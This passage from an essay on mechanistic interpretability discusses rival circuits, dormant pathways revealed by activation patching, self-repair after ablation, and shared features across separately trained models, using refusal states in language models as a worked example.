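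Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer. This criterion would count against many of the 85 circuits, since removing neurons generally changes the activations of those that remain. It is less useful for choosing between "not *p*" and "*q* and not *p*", because both describe the same activations.

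### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences about two people. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each preferred the right name on every sentence when all other connections were set to zero. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits, and conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation.

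Their own figures are a reason to doubt this. When the first circuit is removed and everything else is kept, accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence about what it does in the intact model.

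Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a similar observation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the search for circuits picks out one of many equivalent subsets of a single mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats a sequence of tokens. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules, so the failure to find separate mechanisms in the Pythia models isn't just due to insensitive tests.

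Something similar may explain rival groups of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. For each question, he replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from the question about the hero, which usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. In 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

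These subsets need not be separate realisers. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted most of the effect of a subset. If the model only narrowly prefers "Scar", either half of the neurons can therefore change its answer, even if all 12 belong to one distributed state. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model was unsure, but only 4 of 13 where it was confident, although he chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data.

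### Patches through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also bring a new pathway into use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden neurons:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed but is always 0.

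Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter inserts the reading that an input of 5 produces along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). That reading is 2.83 higher than the original, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch works by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, but the result makes it look as though the network stores *x* along this direction. Using only natural readings doesn't prevent this, because the network can produce the inserted reading by itself but not the activation (3, 2, 1).

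Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in each of two places: the residual stream and an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

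| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that the next weights cancel out eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Replacing the whole MLP layer also transfers everything the MLP direction carries, but doesn't move the model towards the wrong name.

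Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, because they regard it as a fact about how the network's representations are arranged, which a good method should find. They also drop the disconnected part of h₃, which plainly carries the signal, and calculate that the patched output is then only 1.8 instead of 5. By that standard h₃ would be an illusion too. Their calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1. Doing so restores the full output of 5, but the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test doesn't single out h₃ in this network with or without rescaling.

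Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden coordinates swaps the directions. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix components that the architecture keeps separate, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the boundaries between those components are real divisions in the computation.

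Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, which they treat as a failure to find anything. A large reduction in the model's preference for the right name can also leave the answer unchanged. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such reductions matter because several components may each contribute part of a signal. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a good direction, with an accuracy of about 70%.

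For a functionalist, a dormant pathway is not a realiser, because the input never activates it in ordinary runs, even though it has the right effects when somebody activates it. If changing activations along one direction in an MLP layer makes the model refuse, but replacing the whole layer's values with those from a refused request does not, the direction is probably a way to control refusal that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

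### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

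Self-repair is the difference between a component's direct contribution to the output and the loss in output when the component is removed. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 2.5. Self-repair has made up the other 1.5, and an experimenter who looks only at the output will underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than a third. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every attention head of a Pythia model on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete.

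Some of this compensation comes from reduced suppression rather than from a backup. In GPT-2, a few heads copy the right name in the sentences about Mary and John, and two later heads lower its score. When the copying heads are ablated, the later heads have less to suppress, so the score falls less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to those two later heads. Other heads do act more like backups, since they attend to the name more after the ablation and raise its score.

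A proper dog state with a backup can fail the last clause of the Ramsey sentence for dogs, which says that without *x* the score for "dog" typically stays low, because self-repair can let the backup raise the score. The backup isn't a second realiser in the normal run, since it takes over only when the first state is missing. One could fix the clause by requiring the score to stay low when *x* is absent and later components keep the values they had before the ablation. The same change would help with refusal.

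### Comparing algorithms across networks

Functionalists expect different systems to fill the same role in different ways, so to compare two networks they need a way to recognise the same algorithm in different components. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a method that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

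To apply this to two models, they create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

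1 − |2p − 1|

If the two models have the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.2 if the variant is closer 90% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

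They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about Mary and John, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. This is encouraging, but the families also differ in their training data, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. The method also requires a known circuit, which researchers use to decide which components they can safely alter. If a model has many valid circuits, the variants will depend on which one the researchers started from.

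### Shared features in separately trained models

A more common question is whether separately trained networks have similar representations. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across networks, but the distances between neighbours differed. For instance, two networks might both place a poodle next to other poodles, but at different distances.

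Agreement about neighbours doesn't show that two networks have a feature for the same concept. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects and summarised each model by 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight. They then measured how well each dimension matched its counterparts in the other models, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

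The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension was well short of the maximum. Untrained networks scored close to 0, which suggests that the sharing comes from learning. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by a concept, such as animals or food. Architecture did not explain the differences.

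This makes it plausible that many classifiers have a counterpart to "dog" or at least "animal". But the shared dimensions were no more important to a model's similarity structure than the unshared ones, so a list of shared concepts would leave out much of what each model represents. The study also concerns only which photographs go together, whereas a dog detector must also affect the label.

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from sparse autoencoders. Even two dictionaries for the same model differ in many entries, so matching separately trained dictionaries across models will make the models look more different than they are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the entries that fail to recur have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

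Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid this by training one dictionary for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but entry 500, for example, is the same entry for all four. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieved. The strengths of its entries were 1.8 times as highly correlated across models as those of entries trained separately and matched afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with 32 active entries out of 32,768. Two models shared about 24 of their 32 active entries, which is an overlap of about 0.6 of the entries active in either model. The overlap was just as high for a model that wasn't used to train the dictionary.

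Some of this agreement comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues trained each model's entries to reconstruct the other models' activations too, which favours features the models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that a related kind of dictionary is also biased towards shared features. The result for the new model is harder to explain this way, but it still shows only when entries are active, not what they cause. A dictionary could have one entry for harmful requests in two chat models even if that entry led to refusal in only one of them.

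### Several realisers or an underspecified role

If two separately trained models refuse using different features, those features can still play the same role, which is ordinary multiple realisation. Features that the models share suggest that the concept is one training tends to produce, not just one people find convenient.

Rival candidates within a single model need more explanation. They may be parts of one distributed state, like Yavuz's neurons, or pathways that work only when an experimenter activates them. They may also all qualify because the role is defined too loosely. The interpretations "not *p*" and "*q* and not *p*" both passed because the test covered only normal runs, and an extra clause about the missing state would eliminate one of them. If a refusal state is anything that makes a model decline, every direction in a refusal cone will qualify, and so will separate states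 behind each of the eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that adding clauses won't help if a state can be anything that some function picks out.

A network might have two realisers of the same concept at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that suggests how to test for this. While a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

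An investigator could do the same with two candidate refusal states. Both would have to be active when the model refuses an ordinary harmful request, which rules out dormant pathways, including backups. Removing either state alone should leave refusal intact, and removing both should stop it. The investigator would also have to check whether the two states feed into a common later state that is necessary for refusal. If they do, that later state is the better candidate for *r*, and the two earlier ones are separate routes to it.
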